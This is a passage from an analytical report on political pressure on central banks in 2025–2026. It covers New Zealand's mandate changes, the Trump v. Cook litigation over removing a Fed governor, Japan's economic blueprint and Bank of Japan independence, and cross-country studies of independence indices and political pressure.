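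At the end of November the parties had no coalition agreement. Luxon's government stayed on as a caretaker, and by convention a caretaker cannot make significant decisions alone except in an emergency. The new Parliament had to meet by 14 January 2027, according to *Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election* (2026). Until a new government and Parliament decided otherwise, the committee's only economic goal was stable prices.

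After the election, the parties that might support an employment goal (Labour, the Greens, Te Pāti Māori and New Zealand First) had 70 seats, and those likely to oppose it (National and ACT) had 53. But New Zealand First was negotiating to join a government with National, and it had tolerated the repeal in the same situation three years earlier. Whether the goal returns may depend on how much Peters wants it compared with other policies and a Cabinet post.

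### Why the goal did not last

The employment goal was law for less than five years, while the single goal before it had lasted almost thirty. New Zealand has one house of Parliament, so a government with a majority can rewrite the central bank's mandate in days. Labour and New Zealand First added the goal with a simple majority, and three parties later removed it the same way. In the United States, by contrast, the House of Representatives passed bills in 2015 and 2017 to tighten the 2010 lending limits, but neither became law.

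The ease of passing laws cannot be the whole explanation, since Parliament could have changed the single goal with a simple majority at any time in those thirty years. Labour led governments from 1999 to 2008 and kept the goal through two reviews of monetary policy. The difference later was that the two largest parties disagreed about the mandate. The Treasury had warned that each amendment could make the next one easier. It preferred issuing a new remit, which would have kept the Act out of the dispute. But the ranking of the goals would have been no more permanent, because a later minister could have replaced the remit too.

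The goal was also easy to reverse because it had little effect on the committee's decisions. If it had changed them a great deal, trade unions and employers would have had strong reasons to fight over the repeal. But both officials and private economists expected interest rates to stay much the same, so politicians could show voters that they were acting on jobs or inflation without having to defend a visible change in mortgage rates.

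The repeal removed the employment goal but kept the parts of the 2018 reform that gave ministers more power. The finance minister could still issue the remit without the governor's signature and appoint members of the committee on the board's recommendation. Ministers of any party can use those powers to pursue whichever goal they prefer, so a new government has little reason to give them up.

The next government will have several scheduled chances to reconsider the mandate. A review of how the 2021 Act has worked is due by the end of 2027, and the Reserve Bank plans its own full review of monetary policy that year. The Bank's next advice on the remit is due in 2028, according to its *Reserve Bank welcomes findings of independent review of Covid-19 monetary policy* (2026). If ministers waited for that advice, they would avoid the sudden changes that worried the OECD. But an election is due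 by late 2029, and a new majority could reverse their decision.

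## How the American and Japanese governments pressed their central banks without new laws, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026 the American and Japanese governments put pressure on their central banks without changing the law, whereas New Zealand's governments had changed their central bank's goal through Acts of Parliament. President Trump, who wanted much lower interest rates, tried to dismiss a member of the Federal Reserve Board, but the Supreme Court blocked his first attempt. His Justice Department also investigated the Board's chairman. In Japan, Sanae Takaichi's government used an economic plan to stress the Bank of Japan's duty to cooperate. It changed its wording after bond yields rose, though it is hard to show that the rise caused the change.

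### One seat on the Board

On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter online accusing Lisa Cook of mortgage fraud. President Biden had appointed Cook as a Federal Reserve governor, with a term running to 2038. Less than 30 minutes later Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!", according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). On 25 August he sent her a letter of dismissal, the first time in the Federal Reserve's 111 years that a president had tried to fire a governor.

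The accusation concerns two loans that Cook took out in 2021, before she joined the Board. On 18 June she borrowed $203,000 on a property in Michigan and agreed to use it as her main home for at least a year. Fourteen days later she borrowed $540,000 on a property in Georgia and made the same commitment. Lenders often charge less for a loan on a main home, so a deliberately false statement could be a crime. Cook denies any fraud, and prosecutors have not charged her. She argues that Trump wanted to remove her because of her decisions on interest rates.

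AP reports that replacing Cook would let Trump gain a majority on the seven-member Board. That majority alone would not give him control of interest rates, because they are set by the Federal Open Market Committee, where the seven governors vote alongside five presidents of regional Reserve Banks. But the Board sets the interest that commercial banks earn on their accounts at the Federal Reserve, though by custom it follows the committee's decision. It can also suspend or remove Reserve Bank officers, so a majority loyal to Trump could threaten the positions of some of the five committee members he does not appoint.

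Cook sued to keep her job. On 9 September 2025 a district judge ordered the Federal Reserve to let her keep working during the case, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). An appeals court refused to suspend the order. The government then asked the Supreme Court to suspend it, and the justices took nine months to decide. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, complained that a brief order in the autumn would have been enough and that the delay had halted proceedings in the lower courts. The delay helped Cook, who kept her vote throughout and used it to support three rate cuts in late 2025.

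### The investigation of Powell and the arrival of Warsh

In January 2026, while the Supreme Court considered Cook's case, the Justice Department opened a criminal investigation of Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve's chairman, and served the Federal Reserve with subpoenas. The investigation concerned his Senate testimony about renovating the Federal Reserve's offices. Powell said publicly that the threat of charges was really a response to interest rate decisions that the president disliked.

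The investigation hindered Trump's plan to replace Powell. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Senate committee that examines Federal Reserve nominees, said he would oppose all of them until the matter was resolved, and his party had only a narrow majority on the committee. In late April the Justice Department said the investigation had ended. According to AP, this removed a major obstacle to confirming Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, as Powell's successor. The timing suggests that the Senate's power over appointments did more to end the investigation than any court did, though the department may have had other reasons.

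Warsh became chairman in May. Trump had threatened to fire Powell if he did not leave the Board when his term as chairman ended, but Powell stayed on as a governor, so Trump did not get another seat to fill.

The change of chairman did not bring quick rate cuts. At Warsh's first meeting the committee voted unanimously to keep the rate between 3.5 and 3.75 percent, where it had been all year. *Supreme Court Rules Trump Cannot Remove Lisa Cook From Fed* (Coen, 2026) attributes the decision to uncertainty about inflation during the war in Iran. By late August officials were divided over whether to hold the rate or raise it, according to The Business Times' *US Fed’s Cook denies wrongdoing as Trump renews bid to fire her*. Warsh arrived alone and when inflation was high, whereas Haruhiko Kuroda, who changed the Bank of Japan's course within weeks in 2013, took over with two new deputies when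 prices were falling.

### The process that the Court required

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, and Brett Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices joined it. Formally, the Court decided only whether the district judge's order should stay in force during the lawsuit. To get the order suspended, the government had to show that it would probably win on appeal, so Roberts examined its legal arguments one by one.

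The government first argued that the president alone decides what counts as "cause", and that no court may review his decision. Roberts agreed that only the president can decide to remove a governor, short of impeachment, but held that courts must still interpret the limits Congress wrote into the statute. The government also argued that any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence" was sufficient cause. Third, it argued that a court could not keep a governor in office during the lawsuit, and could at most award her back pay afterwards. Roberts pointed out that accepting any one of these arguments would have made the protection against removal almost worthless. A president could fire a governor for an absurd reason and benefit from the vacancy for years, even if he eventually lost in court.

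After rejecting all three, the Supreme Court decided the case on procedure. The Federal Reserve Act does not mention a hearing, but the Court had written in *Reagan v. United States* (1901) that "notice and hearing are essential" before removing an officer who serves a fixed term, and it repeated the rule in 1903. Roberts reasoned that Congress knew this rule when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913, gave governors fixed terms and allowed removal only for cause.

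Before making a final decision, the president must tell the governor the charges, explain the evidence, provide some way to respond and set a deadline. He does not have to meet the governor or hold anything like a trial, and an exchange of documents may be enough. The government had claimed that Trump's social media post gave Cook notice and a chance to reply. Roberts answered that the post neither invited a reply nor clearly stated the charge.

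Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the majority had added words to the statute. Other laws of the period expressly required notice and a hearing, and this one did not. He also thought a remark in a 1901 case was too little to prove that the phrase had a settled meaning. His objection to the method is reasonable, but the government had weakened its position by conceding that a statute listing specific causes would require a hearing even if it did not mention one. The 1901 opinion applied that rule to listed causes and fixed terms in the same sentence.

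### What the Court left undecided

The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, and the record before it did not include the mortgage documents. It also did not define "cause", but it rejected the government's definition as too loose and Cook's as too strict. Cook had argued that the word covers only poor performance in office, such as neglect of duty, or being ineligible for the post in the first place. Her definition would have excluded anything she did privately in 2021.

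Between these positions, Roberts set a "substantial threshold". A court should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to a governor's duties, and whether the charge shows that the person is unfit or the president simply wants a "more congenial" replacement. Otherwise, he argued, any past mistake could serve as a pretext for removal, and governors would know this when they voted on interest rates.

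Under this threshold, Cook can argue that a mistake on a form from before her appointment, with no charges against her, is too minor and too remote from monetary policy to justify removal. The government can reply that a bank regulator needs to be honest in financial matters. The district judge had agreed with Cook that only conduct in office can be cause, but the Supreme Court did not accept so narrow a definition.

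Justice Amy Coney Barrett also saw a problem with the district judge's order, which forbids removing Cook "on the basis of the grounds stated" in Trump's August 2025 letter. Those grounds were the mortgages, so Barrett read the order as barring Trump from dismissing Cook over them even after a perfect hearing. The majority replied that the order covers only the dismissal in that letter and that Trump may try again. Barrett's reading is closer to the words of the order, but the majority's binds the lower courts.

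Japanese law leaves less room for such a dispute, because it lists only a few grounds for dismissing a member of the Policy Board, and an unproven accusation is not one of them.

### Why the Federal Reserve was the exception

On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ended such protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Six justices overturned a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, and held that the president must be free to dismiss the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. According to AP, the reasoning extends to other agencies, including those for labour relations and product safety. The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far.

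Roberts based the exception on history. In 1791 Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States, run by directors who answered to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed it, feared that even a suspicion of political control would destroy confidence in the bank. Congress chartered a similar second bank in 1816, and the president appointed only five of its 25 directors. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832, and five major panics followed before Congress created the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court concluded that the founders had kept monetary policy away from the president, so Congress may do the same.

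The dissenters disputed this comparison. Thomas pointed out that the early banks did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or act as lender of last resort. He considered the Federal Reserve Board an executive agency like the others because it can fine a bank up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting rules and ban people from working in banking. Barrett asked how history could support both a rule without exceptions and an exception to it. She also wondered whether all of the Board's regulatory powers are related closely enough to monetary policy to qualify.

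These objections are strong because the exception rests on the Board's role in setting interest rates, while much of its work is supervision. The best argument for presidential control of the Federal Reserve is now that it holds the supervisory powers it fought to keep in 2010. In a footnote, the majority upheld the powers the Federal Reserve already has, but would not promise the same protection if Congress added regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy.

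Practical worries mattered too. Kavanaugh wrote that if the Court left the question open after *Slaughter*, people might think the president could immediately remove several governors, which could cause turmoil in the world economy. The government had not asked the Court to decide the question and had accepted for this case that the protection is constitutional, so Barrett and Alito thought the majority should not have decided it. The decision gave the Federal Reserve a clearer legal position than it had before Trump tried to fire Cook.

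### The second attempt

On 20 July 2026 both sides asked the appeals court to send the case back to the district judge. Raw Story's *Trump abandons appeal after Supreme Court smackdown* (2026) presented this as a retreat, but the White House began again on 5 August. It told Cook by letter that the president was considering her removal and gave her until 26 August to respond, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board* (2026). Dan Scavino, the deputy chief of staff, wrote that there was a "distinct nexus" between care in financial matters and a governor's duties. Roberts had used the word "nexus", and the letter followed his instructions closely. In a speech on the same day, Cook said she was "prepared to act" if inflation did not slow.

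Cook's lawyer, Abbe Lowell, responded on 26 August that describing the Georgia property as a main home was "an entirely inadvertent oversight" on a form the lender had supplied, according to CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook pushes back on Trump firing threat*. He wrote that Cook had told the lender it was a second home, and that nobody had claimed she got a better interest rate. The White House had also noted that she advertised the property for rent about 14 months after signing. Lowell replied that she had decided not to rent it out.

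Trump then set up a "committee of inquiry" made up of Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. The name comes from a committee that President Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials. Roberts had cited Taft's committee in his opinion as an example of a process that went beyond what the law requires.

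Lowell objected to the committee as well as the charge. He argued that Hassett's earlier comments about Cook showed Hassett had already made up his mind. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that Cook would have to hand over her documents at once but would see the White House's evidence only seven days before the hearing. The White House would not say what standard of "cause" the committee would use. Lowell said in a letter on 17 November that Cook would not attend the hearing, which the committee had set for 14 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal Reserve’s Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). The administration had warned that it might treat her absence as evidence against her.

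The Los Angeles Times mentions no court ruling later than June. If Trump dismisses Cook after the hearing, the courts will have to decide whether the mortgages are cause for removal, a question the Supreme Court avoided. Her refusal carries some risk, because the Court required only an opportunity to respond and she used one in August. But a committee of the president's own appointees will do little to convince a judge that he was not simply looking for a governor more to his liking.

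### The idea of a new accord

In a television interview in July 2025, before his nomination, Warsh called for a new agreement between the Federal Reserve and the Treasury, like the 1951 accord that freed the Federal Reserve from holding down bond yields. Under his version, which does not depend on dismissing anyone, the chairman and the Treasury Secretary would jointly tell markets how large they wanted the Federal Reserve's bond holdings to be. Warsh had long thought those holdings too large.

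Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a related argument in an essay that September, saying the Federal Reserve should keep to simpler tools and a narrow mandate, and buy bonds on a large scale only in real emergencies and in coordination with the rest of the government. Neither the interview nor the essay included a draft agreement, so the details that would determine its effect were missing.

The Federal Reserve and the Treasury have a sensible reason to coordinate, because otherwise one can undo the other's work by accident. If the Federal Reserve sells $100 billion of ten-year bonds to shrink its holdings, private investors must absorb them, which tends to raise long-term interest rates. But if the Treasury issues $100 billion fewer ten-year bonds at the same time and borrows for a few months instead, investors hold as many ten-year bonds as before and long-term rates need not rise much.

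The same agreement could also weaken the Federal Reserve. An "accord" could be a promise to buy bonds only in emergencies, a limit that Paul Tucker and other critics of asset purchases have long wanted. It could also be a promise to keep long-term rates low enough for the Treasury's budget, which would bring back the arrangement that the 1951 accord ended. Japan's Joint Statement was short and general enough for Masaaki Shirakawa and Kuroda to run very different policies under it. The effect of an American accord with no numbers would probably also depend on who led the Treasury and the Federal Reserve.

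### Japan's economic blueprint

Takaichi had called raising interest rates stupid when she ran for her party's leadership in 2024, so investors watched for changes to the Joint Statement after she became prime minister in October 2025. The government and the Bank made the first change in November, but it only updated the name of a government body. The 2 percent target and both sides' promises stayed as they were in 2013.

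The more important text was the 2026 economic blueprint, the cabinet's annual plan of priorities. The June draft cited the Joint Statement and Article 4 of the Bank of Japan Act, which requires the Bank's policy to be compatible with the government's. Both already existed, so the draft created no new duty. But it did not cite Article 3, which protects the Bank's autonomy, and this omission was a fairly clear hint that the government wanted the Bank to cooperate.

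Bond yields rose in the following weeks. The final text, in July, had different wording on monetary policy and a new footnote referring to Article 3. But yields fell when the first report of the draft came out, which makes it harder to conclude that investors drove yields up because the government threatened the Bank's independence, and that the government then backed down.

The two movements can be consistent. The yield on a ten-year bond is roughly the average short-term rate investors expect over ten years, plus an extra return for risks such as inflation. Suppose these are 1.5 percent and 1 percent, for a yield of 2.5 percent. If investors think political pressure will keep short-term rates 0.2 percentage points lower, the yield falls to 2.3 percent. If they later decide that lower rates will mean more inflation and want another 0.5 points to compensate, it rises to 2.8 percent. The same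 draft could therefore push yields down on the first day and up a few weeks later.

But many other things can raise yields over several weeks, including plans for more government borrowing, higher oil prices and the Bank's own rate increases. The first reaction is better evidence about the draft itself, because less other news had time to affect yields, and it is evidence against a market revolt. Rising yields probably gave ministers a reason to reassure investors, and the footnote was an easy way to do so. It is much less certain that fears about the Bank had caused the rise.

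The pressure had no visible effect on interest rates. The Bank raised its rate to 0.75 percent in December 2025, then to 1 percent and 1.25 percent during 2026. In October 2026 it judged that it had in effect reached its 2 percent inflation target. This weakened the government's best argument from the Joint Statement, in which the Bank had promised monetary easing to reach 2 percent. With inflation at the target, ministers have little basis in the statement for requesting low rates, and the Bank can cite it to justify raising them to keep prices stable.

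### Courts and bond markets

An American judge could order the Federal Reserve to keep Cook in office, and the government had to obey while the case went on. Courts also have to give reasons, so later presidents and governors know roughly what the law allows. But courts can act only when someone breaks a law, so none could have stopped Trump from publicly demanding rate cuts or choosing a chairman he hoped would make them.

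Bond investors can react to political pressure on a central bank whether or not it is legal, and without waiting for a lawsuit. A government with large debts feels the effect quickly. Japan's is especially exposed because its debt is so large and because the Bank of Japan stopped holding long-term yields near zero in March 2024. But investors do not protect the Bank reliably, because they care about their returns rather than its autonomy and may welcome political pressure if it promises lower rates for a while. They also do not explain why they sell, so ministers can blame a rise in yields on something else.

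The American threat was also much larger. Trump tried to remove an official during her term, which could have changed votes directly. The Japanese draft only quoted a statute, and the Policy Board could ignore the draft. Nobody knows whether bond yields alone would have stopped an attempt to dismiss a Japanese board member, or whether American courts would have intervened over a blueprint.

### Should elected leaders have more say?

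Thomas made the democratic case against the Federal Reserve's independence more bluntly than Tucker or Lawrence Summers. He argued that the Board exercises government power over banks and individuals, and that the Constitution gives such power to a president whom voters can hold responsible. Even if experts governed the economy better, he wrote, the framers had chosen "government by the people". He also doubted that the Federal Reserve's first century was as successful as the majority described.

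Roberts wrote that Congress had chosen to limit the president's power and could allow dismissal at will, but that Congress, not the courts, would have to make that change. Voters also elect Congress, so the limit has some democratic authority. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added an economic argument, citing former Treasury secretaries who warned that politicians have an incentive to put short-term growth ahead of stable prices. If governors can lose their jobs for resisting political pressure, the public will expect higher inflation even before any governor gives in.

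Thomas's argument is strongest on bank supervision, where keeping promises about inflation is hardly an issue. It does not fit what Trump did on interest rates. Voters can hold a president responsible for monetary policy only if he openly takes charge of it, as New Zealand's law once allowed a government to do by published order. Trump's lawyers instead told the Supreme Court that a disagreement over policy is not cause for dismissal and that Cook's removal was about her mortgages. The Japanese government came closer to what Thomas wants, since it stated its view of monetary policy in a public document and left the Bank to answer for its own decision.

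## What studies of many countries find about political pressure and reform

The United States, Japan and New Zealand are rich democracies with working courts and a free press, so their experience may not be typical. Researchers have compared the central bank laws of up to 192 countries and tracked political pressure on 118 central banks. Most legal changes since 1970 have made central banks more independent. Governments pressure their central banks far more often than they weaken them by law, and they nearly always push for looser monetary policy. Researchers can measure laws fairly well but find it harder to show what pressure achieves.

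### Turning a law into a number

Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, builds an index from 42 questions about the central bank laws of 155 countries, scoring each answer between 0 and 1. For example, a law scores 0.83 if it allows the governor to be dismissed only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if it lets the executive dismiss the governor at will. The questions fall into six groups: the governor and board, monetary policy and conflicts with the government, goals, lending to the government, the central bank's own finances, and reporting. Romelli averages the scores within each group and then averages the six group scores.

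Some questions count much more than others because the groups differ in size, with fourteen questions on the governor and board but only one on goals. The table applies Romelli's scoring rules to changes like those the three countries made or considered. The effects are approximate because he also rescales the final index.

| Change | Questions affected | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|
| Add an employment goal equal in rank to a single price goal | 1 of 1 on goals | −0.08 to −0.13 |
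| Give a central bank with no supervisory role sole charge of bank supervision | 1 of 5 on monetary policy and conflicts | −0.03 |
| Let the president dismiss any board member at will | 2 of 14 on governor and board | −0.02 |
| Require the finance minister's approval for emergency loans to firms | None | 0 |
| Appoint a governor who agrees with the government | None | 0 |

In this calculation, an employment goal lowers the index at least four times as much as the power to fire the whole board. Yet New Zealand's employment goal had little visible effect on interest rates, whereas a president who had that power could probably dictate them. The index is useful for comparing many countries over a long period, but the score can change only slightly even when power shifts substantially.

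It is also debatable whether the question on goals measures independence. De Haan, Bodea and colleagues (2017), in *Central Bank Independence under Threat?*, use an older index that also gives a higher score to a law that puts price stability first. They regard this as an advantage, since theory recommends a central banker who especially dislikes inflation. But they acknowledge that a measure of goal independence would give a lower score to a more specific mandate. The Federal Reserve's vague dual mandate gives it a lot of freedom to choose its aims but lowers its score on these indices.

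### Legal independence since 2008

Romelli found more than 2,000 changes to central bank laws between 1923 and 2023. Of these, 279 raised a country's score on the index of central bank independence and 91 lowered it. These counts are approximate, because his breakdown by period lists 100 reductions since 1950. The average score was 0.46 in the 1980s, 0.61 in the 2000s and 0.67 from 2018 to 2023. Reforms slowed between 2010 and 2015, but from 2016 increases outnumbered reductions by 35 to 7. Romelli concludes that the slowdown was temporary and that most governments still want independent central banks.

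Some of the reductions in the index after 2008 are misleading. Many governments responded to the crisis by giving their central banks a role in supervising commercial banks, which lowers the score. A central bank could therefore gain staff, powers and influence while its score fell. The Federal Reserve fought to keep its supervisory role in 2010, which suggests that central bankers do not always see such a role as a loss.

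*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) covers 192 countries from 1970 to 2023. Of the 426 reforms it records, 345 increased independence and 74 reduced it. Since 2000, however, 42 of the 174 reforms, or 24 percent, have reduced it. Belarus, Ecuador, Turkmenistan and Venezuela had large net falls in independence. The world average independence score has stayed between 0.58 and 0.60 since 2010, without the recent rise that Romelli reports.

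Garriga and Romelli ask different questions, but this cannot fully explain why their results disagree. Romelli also calculates the older index on which Garriga bases hers, and his version rises from 0.63 in 2010–2017 to 0.68 in 2018–2023. The difference in the countries they cover probably matters more. Garriga includes more authoritarian states and more countries whose laws are hard to find, and both groups tend to have less independent central banks. Experts also read the same laws differently, and the correlation between her scores and Romelli's is 0.75, which is high but well short of agreement. Legal independence seems not to have collapsed after 2008, but it is less clear whether it has grown since.

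De Haan and colleagues also report a survey by Alan Blinder and others that asked 54 central bank governors and 158 academics whether central banks had lost independence during the crisis. Almost 80 percent of the governors thought nothing had changed, compared with 43 percent of the academics. About 45 percent of the academics thought central banks had lost at least a little independence. Governors know more about what ministers say to them in private, but they also have a reason to deny giving in to political pressure.

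The published version, *Central bank independence before and after the crisis* (2018), found no strong evidence in the survey or the laws that independence had declined. The only sign of a decline was that governors in advanced countries were leaving office more often. Governors leave for many reasons, so this proves little by itself. But turnover would also rise if governments had begun to rely more on appointments, which VoxEU's *Assessing the threat to central bank independence* describes as a way to influence even a legally independent central bank.

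According to de Haan and colleagues, legal protection of central bank independence probably lowers inflation only where other institutions make governments obey the law, such as a strong democracy, a free press or several bodies able to block a decision. They also discuss the economist Adam Posen's objection that a powerful financial sector that dislikes inflation could produce both low inflation and an independent central bank. Later studies still found a link between independence and low inflation after accounting for the financial sector's strength. This addresses Posen's specific claim, but a general public dislike of inflation could have the same effect and is harder to measure.

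### Why an index misses Japan

Japan's score on an index based on central bank law would have been the same before and after the 2013 Joint Statement, even though the Bank of Japan's bond buying then grew enormously. The statement left the Bank of Japan Act unchanged. The Bank also got a new governor and deputies, but such an index scores who appoints these officials and for how long, not who is chosen.

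The index can also understate a central bank's freedom. Garriga does not class the central banks of Japan or Australia as legally independent at the end of 2023. Yet the Bank of Japan raised interest rates in 2026 under a prime minister who had called such increases stupid. Custom, public opinion and the fear of upsetting investors can protect a central bank even though they are not written into law.

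Public debt can limit a central bank without any legal change or explicit threat. De Haan and colleagues describe fiscal dominance, in which a government borrows so much that the central bank has to keep interest rates low or create money to help it pay. If debt equals 200 percent of GDP, a rate increase of 1 percentage point adds 2 percent of GDP to the government's annual interest bill once it has refinanced all the debt. The central bank may then hesitate to raise rates even if no minister asks it to wait.

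### How often governments apply pressure

Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026) note that recent conflicts have revived concern that governments can get around legal safeguards. Measuring this requires evidence of what politicians do as well as what the law allows.

In *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, Carola Binder (2021; not Sarah Binder, who studies Congress) used regular reports on each country's politics and economy to follow 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. For each quarter, she recorded whether a report described political pressure on the central bank, which direction the pressure took, and whether the bank seemed to resist or give in. About 10 percent of central banks faced pressure in an average year, including many with strong legal protection. Left-wing or nationalist governments were more likely to apply pressure, as were governments that faced few checks or weak competition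 in elections.

In *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), Carola Binder reports that about 39 percent of the central banks studied faced political pressure at least once after 2010. If every bank had the same 10 percent chance of facing pressure each year, roughly 61 percent would have faced it over nine years. The lower observed share suggests that some governments pressure their central banks repeatedly while most leave theirs alone.

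Governments pressure central banks much more often than they reduce their independence by law. Garriga's figures imply that such legal reductions occurred in only about 1 percent of country-years since 2000. Pressure seems to be roughly ten times as frequent in Carola Binder's sample, though the comparison is rough because her sample is smaller and covers a shorter period. In this respect, the American and Japanese governments of 2025 and 2026 behaved more typically than New Zealand's, which rewrote its central bank's goals twice in five years.

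Carola Binder also found that inflation was higher and more persistent where central banks faced pressure. This does not show that pressure caused the inflation, because a government with large debts might both press for low rates and cause inflation by spending too much. Her method also depends on what outsiders notice. A minister who attacks the governor on television will appear in the reports, but one who telephones privately may not, and neither will a governor who cuts rates early to avoid a quarrel. The 10 percent figure is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, although analysts could mistake ordinary criticism for pressure.

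### Presidents' meetings with the Federal Reserve

Presidents' daily schedules provide some evidence of private pressure on the Federal Reserve. In *Political Pressure on the Fed*, Drechsel (2026) collected data by hand from these schedules to count personal interactions between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016, from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama. The schedules list the time, place, length and participants of each meeting.

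Presidents also talk to the Federal Reserve when the economy is in trouble, and the Federal Reserve may then cut rates for good reasons, so a meeting does not necessarily indicate pressure. Drechsel therefore needed a case in which the motive was clearly political. In 1971 Richard Nixon wanted easier money before the next year's election and pressed Arthur Burns, the Federal Reserve's chairman, to provide it. Maryland Today, the news service of Drechsel's university, reports that Nixon met Federal Reserve officials 34 times in 1971.

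Drechsel then used a structural vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts each variable, such as the interest rate or the number of meetings, from recent values of all of them. The differences between predictions and outcomes are surprises that may have many causes, so he added restrictions to isolate those caused by political pressure. According to Handlan (2024), *Discussion*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the paper, a pressure shock had to increase meetings, lower interest rates, raise inflation and fit the events of late 1971. The model could then estimate what usually followed such a shock.

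Drechsel found that pressure to ease policy raises prices strongly and persistently, with no gain in economic activity. This is close to what Kydland and Prescott's theory predicts. In an earlier version of the paper, he estimated that pressure like Nixon's in 1971 eventually raised the price level by 16 percent. But if the restrictions he used to identify political pressure require inflation to rise at first, that initial rise is an assumption. The interesting results are then how long the effect lasted and the lack of extra output.

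The result depends heavily on whether 1971 was a clean example of political pressure. Handlan points out that many things pushed up prices in the 1970s, including two steps Nixon took in August 1971. He ended the dollar's convertibility into gold, which weakened the dollar and made imports more expensive, and he froze wages and prices, which delayed price increases. The model's estimate of how pressure on Burns affected prices might include part of these effects. Handlan also notes that the press covers meetings between presidents and chairmen. If people read about them and expect more inflation, prices could rise even if the Federal Reserve resists. That would still be harm from political pressure, but it would not show that the pressure had changed monetary policy.

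### Presidential tweets and interest rate futures

In *Threats to central bank independence*, Bianchi, Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2023) studied tweets from Donald Trump's first term that criticised the Federal Reserve. Each tweet has an exact time, so they could compare the prices of futures contracts just before and just after it. These contracts pay out according to the Federal Reserve's policy rate in a later month. If a contract implies a rate of 2.25 percent before a tweet and 2.24 percent after, investors have lowered their forecast by 0.01 percentage points. The short window matters because little other news is likely to arrive within it.

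On average, the tweets lowered the interest rate that investors expected, and the effect was larger for dates further ahead. An earlier version of the paper by Bianchi, Kind and Kung (2020) put the average cumulative effect at about 0.1 percentage points and the largest at 0.185 points. The Federal Reserve usually changes its rate by 0.25 points, so an effect of 0.1 points is equivalent to a rise of 40 percentage points in the probability investors assigned to one extra cut.

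After the tweets, expected interest rates fell and share prices rose, which fits the idea that investors expected easier money. Bad news about the economy, or plans for tariffs that might slow it, could also have led investors to expect rate cuts, but such news would normally have lowered share prices. Long-term government bond yields also fell, as they did when the first report of Japan's economic blueprint came out in 2026, so investors did not immediately demand much extra return for future inflation.

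This is good evidence that investors thought Trump might influence the Federal Reserve, but not that he did. The Federal Reserve cut its rate three times in 2019, but trade tensions and low inflation were reasons to cut regardless of Trump. Bianchi and colleagues can identify the first reaction to a public attack much more precisely than Drechsel can identify private pressure. But Drechsel can follow prices for years, and most of the harm in his results comes later.

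### Blame and reform in Congress

Binder and Spindel argue in *The Myth of Independence* that Congress changes the Federal Reserve's powers because its members want to win the next election. They need someone to blame when the economy does badly, and the Federal Reserve is easy to blame because it makes unpopular decisions and cannot campaign against members of Congress. But members also need a central bank that can prevent the next crisis, so they often give it more power and demand more oversight at the same time. The book traces this cycle from the panic of 1907, which led to the Federal Reserve's creation, through the Depression and the inflation of the 1970s to the 2008 crisis. A Cato Institute review counts 19 occasions on which Congress revisited the Federal Reserve Act up to 2010.

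This differs from the usual argument that delegating monetary policy to central banks cures inflation. Binder and Spindel consider that argument a product of the 1970s and 1980s, when inflation was the main problem. Over a longer period, falling prices have been the problem more often. Binder and Spindel argue that the Federal Reserve and Congress depend on each other, and that the Federal Reserve can act freely only while it keeps enough political support.

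The 2010 law fits much of this argument. Congress passed it after a crash, while unemployment was above 9 percent, and anger at the bailouts helped supporters of an audit win votes. The law gave the Federal Reserve more supervisory power and also subjected it to more oversight.

Blame explains other parts of the law less well. Section 1101 took away the Federal Reserve's power to rescue a single firm, a power it had largely stopped wanting. Congress gave the new veto over emergency lending to the Treasury Secretary rather than keeping it. Blame can explain why members wanted to restrict the rescues, but not why they trusted an executive branch official to enforce the restriction. The need for speed in a panic is a simpler reason. Congress also left interest rate policy almost untouched, although that policy was at least partly responsible for the economy voters were complaining about.

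Later events give the account mixed support. In *How Congress Governs the Federal Reserve*, an article adapted from the book, Spindel (2017) predicts that Congress will keep setting goals that follow the public's priorities and threatening action when the Federal Reserve fails. The House passed harsh bills in 2015 and 2017, but neither became law. Congress also did not rewrite the Federal Reserve's powers after inflation reached a forty-year high in 2022. Unemployment was low at the time, so perhaps inflation alone does not produce enough blame. Alternatively, a divided Congress may have been unable to agree on a remedy. The dispute over Lisa Cook's seat is outside the theory's main subject because the pressure came from a president rather than Congress.

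In other countries, a crisis can lead governments to give up power as well as take it back. Romelli found in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* that high inflation, loans from the International Monetary Fund, democratic reforms and nationalist governments all help to predict changes in central bank laws. The Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, has promoted central bank independence. A government may therefore respond to high inflation by limiting its own power over the central bank, as New Zealand did in 1989. In 2023 New Zealand responded to inflation by narrowing the bank's mandate. This change also raises the bank's score on the usual indices of independence, even though elected politicians made it to assert their own authority.

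### Britain, Australia and the euro area

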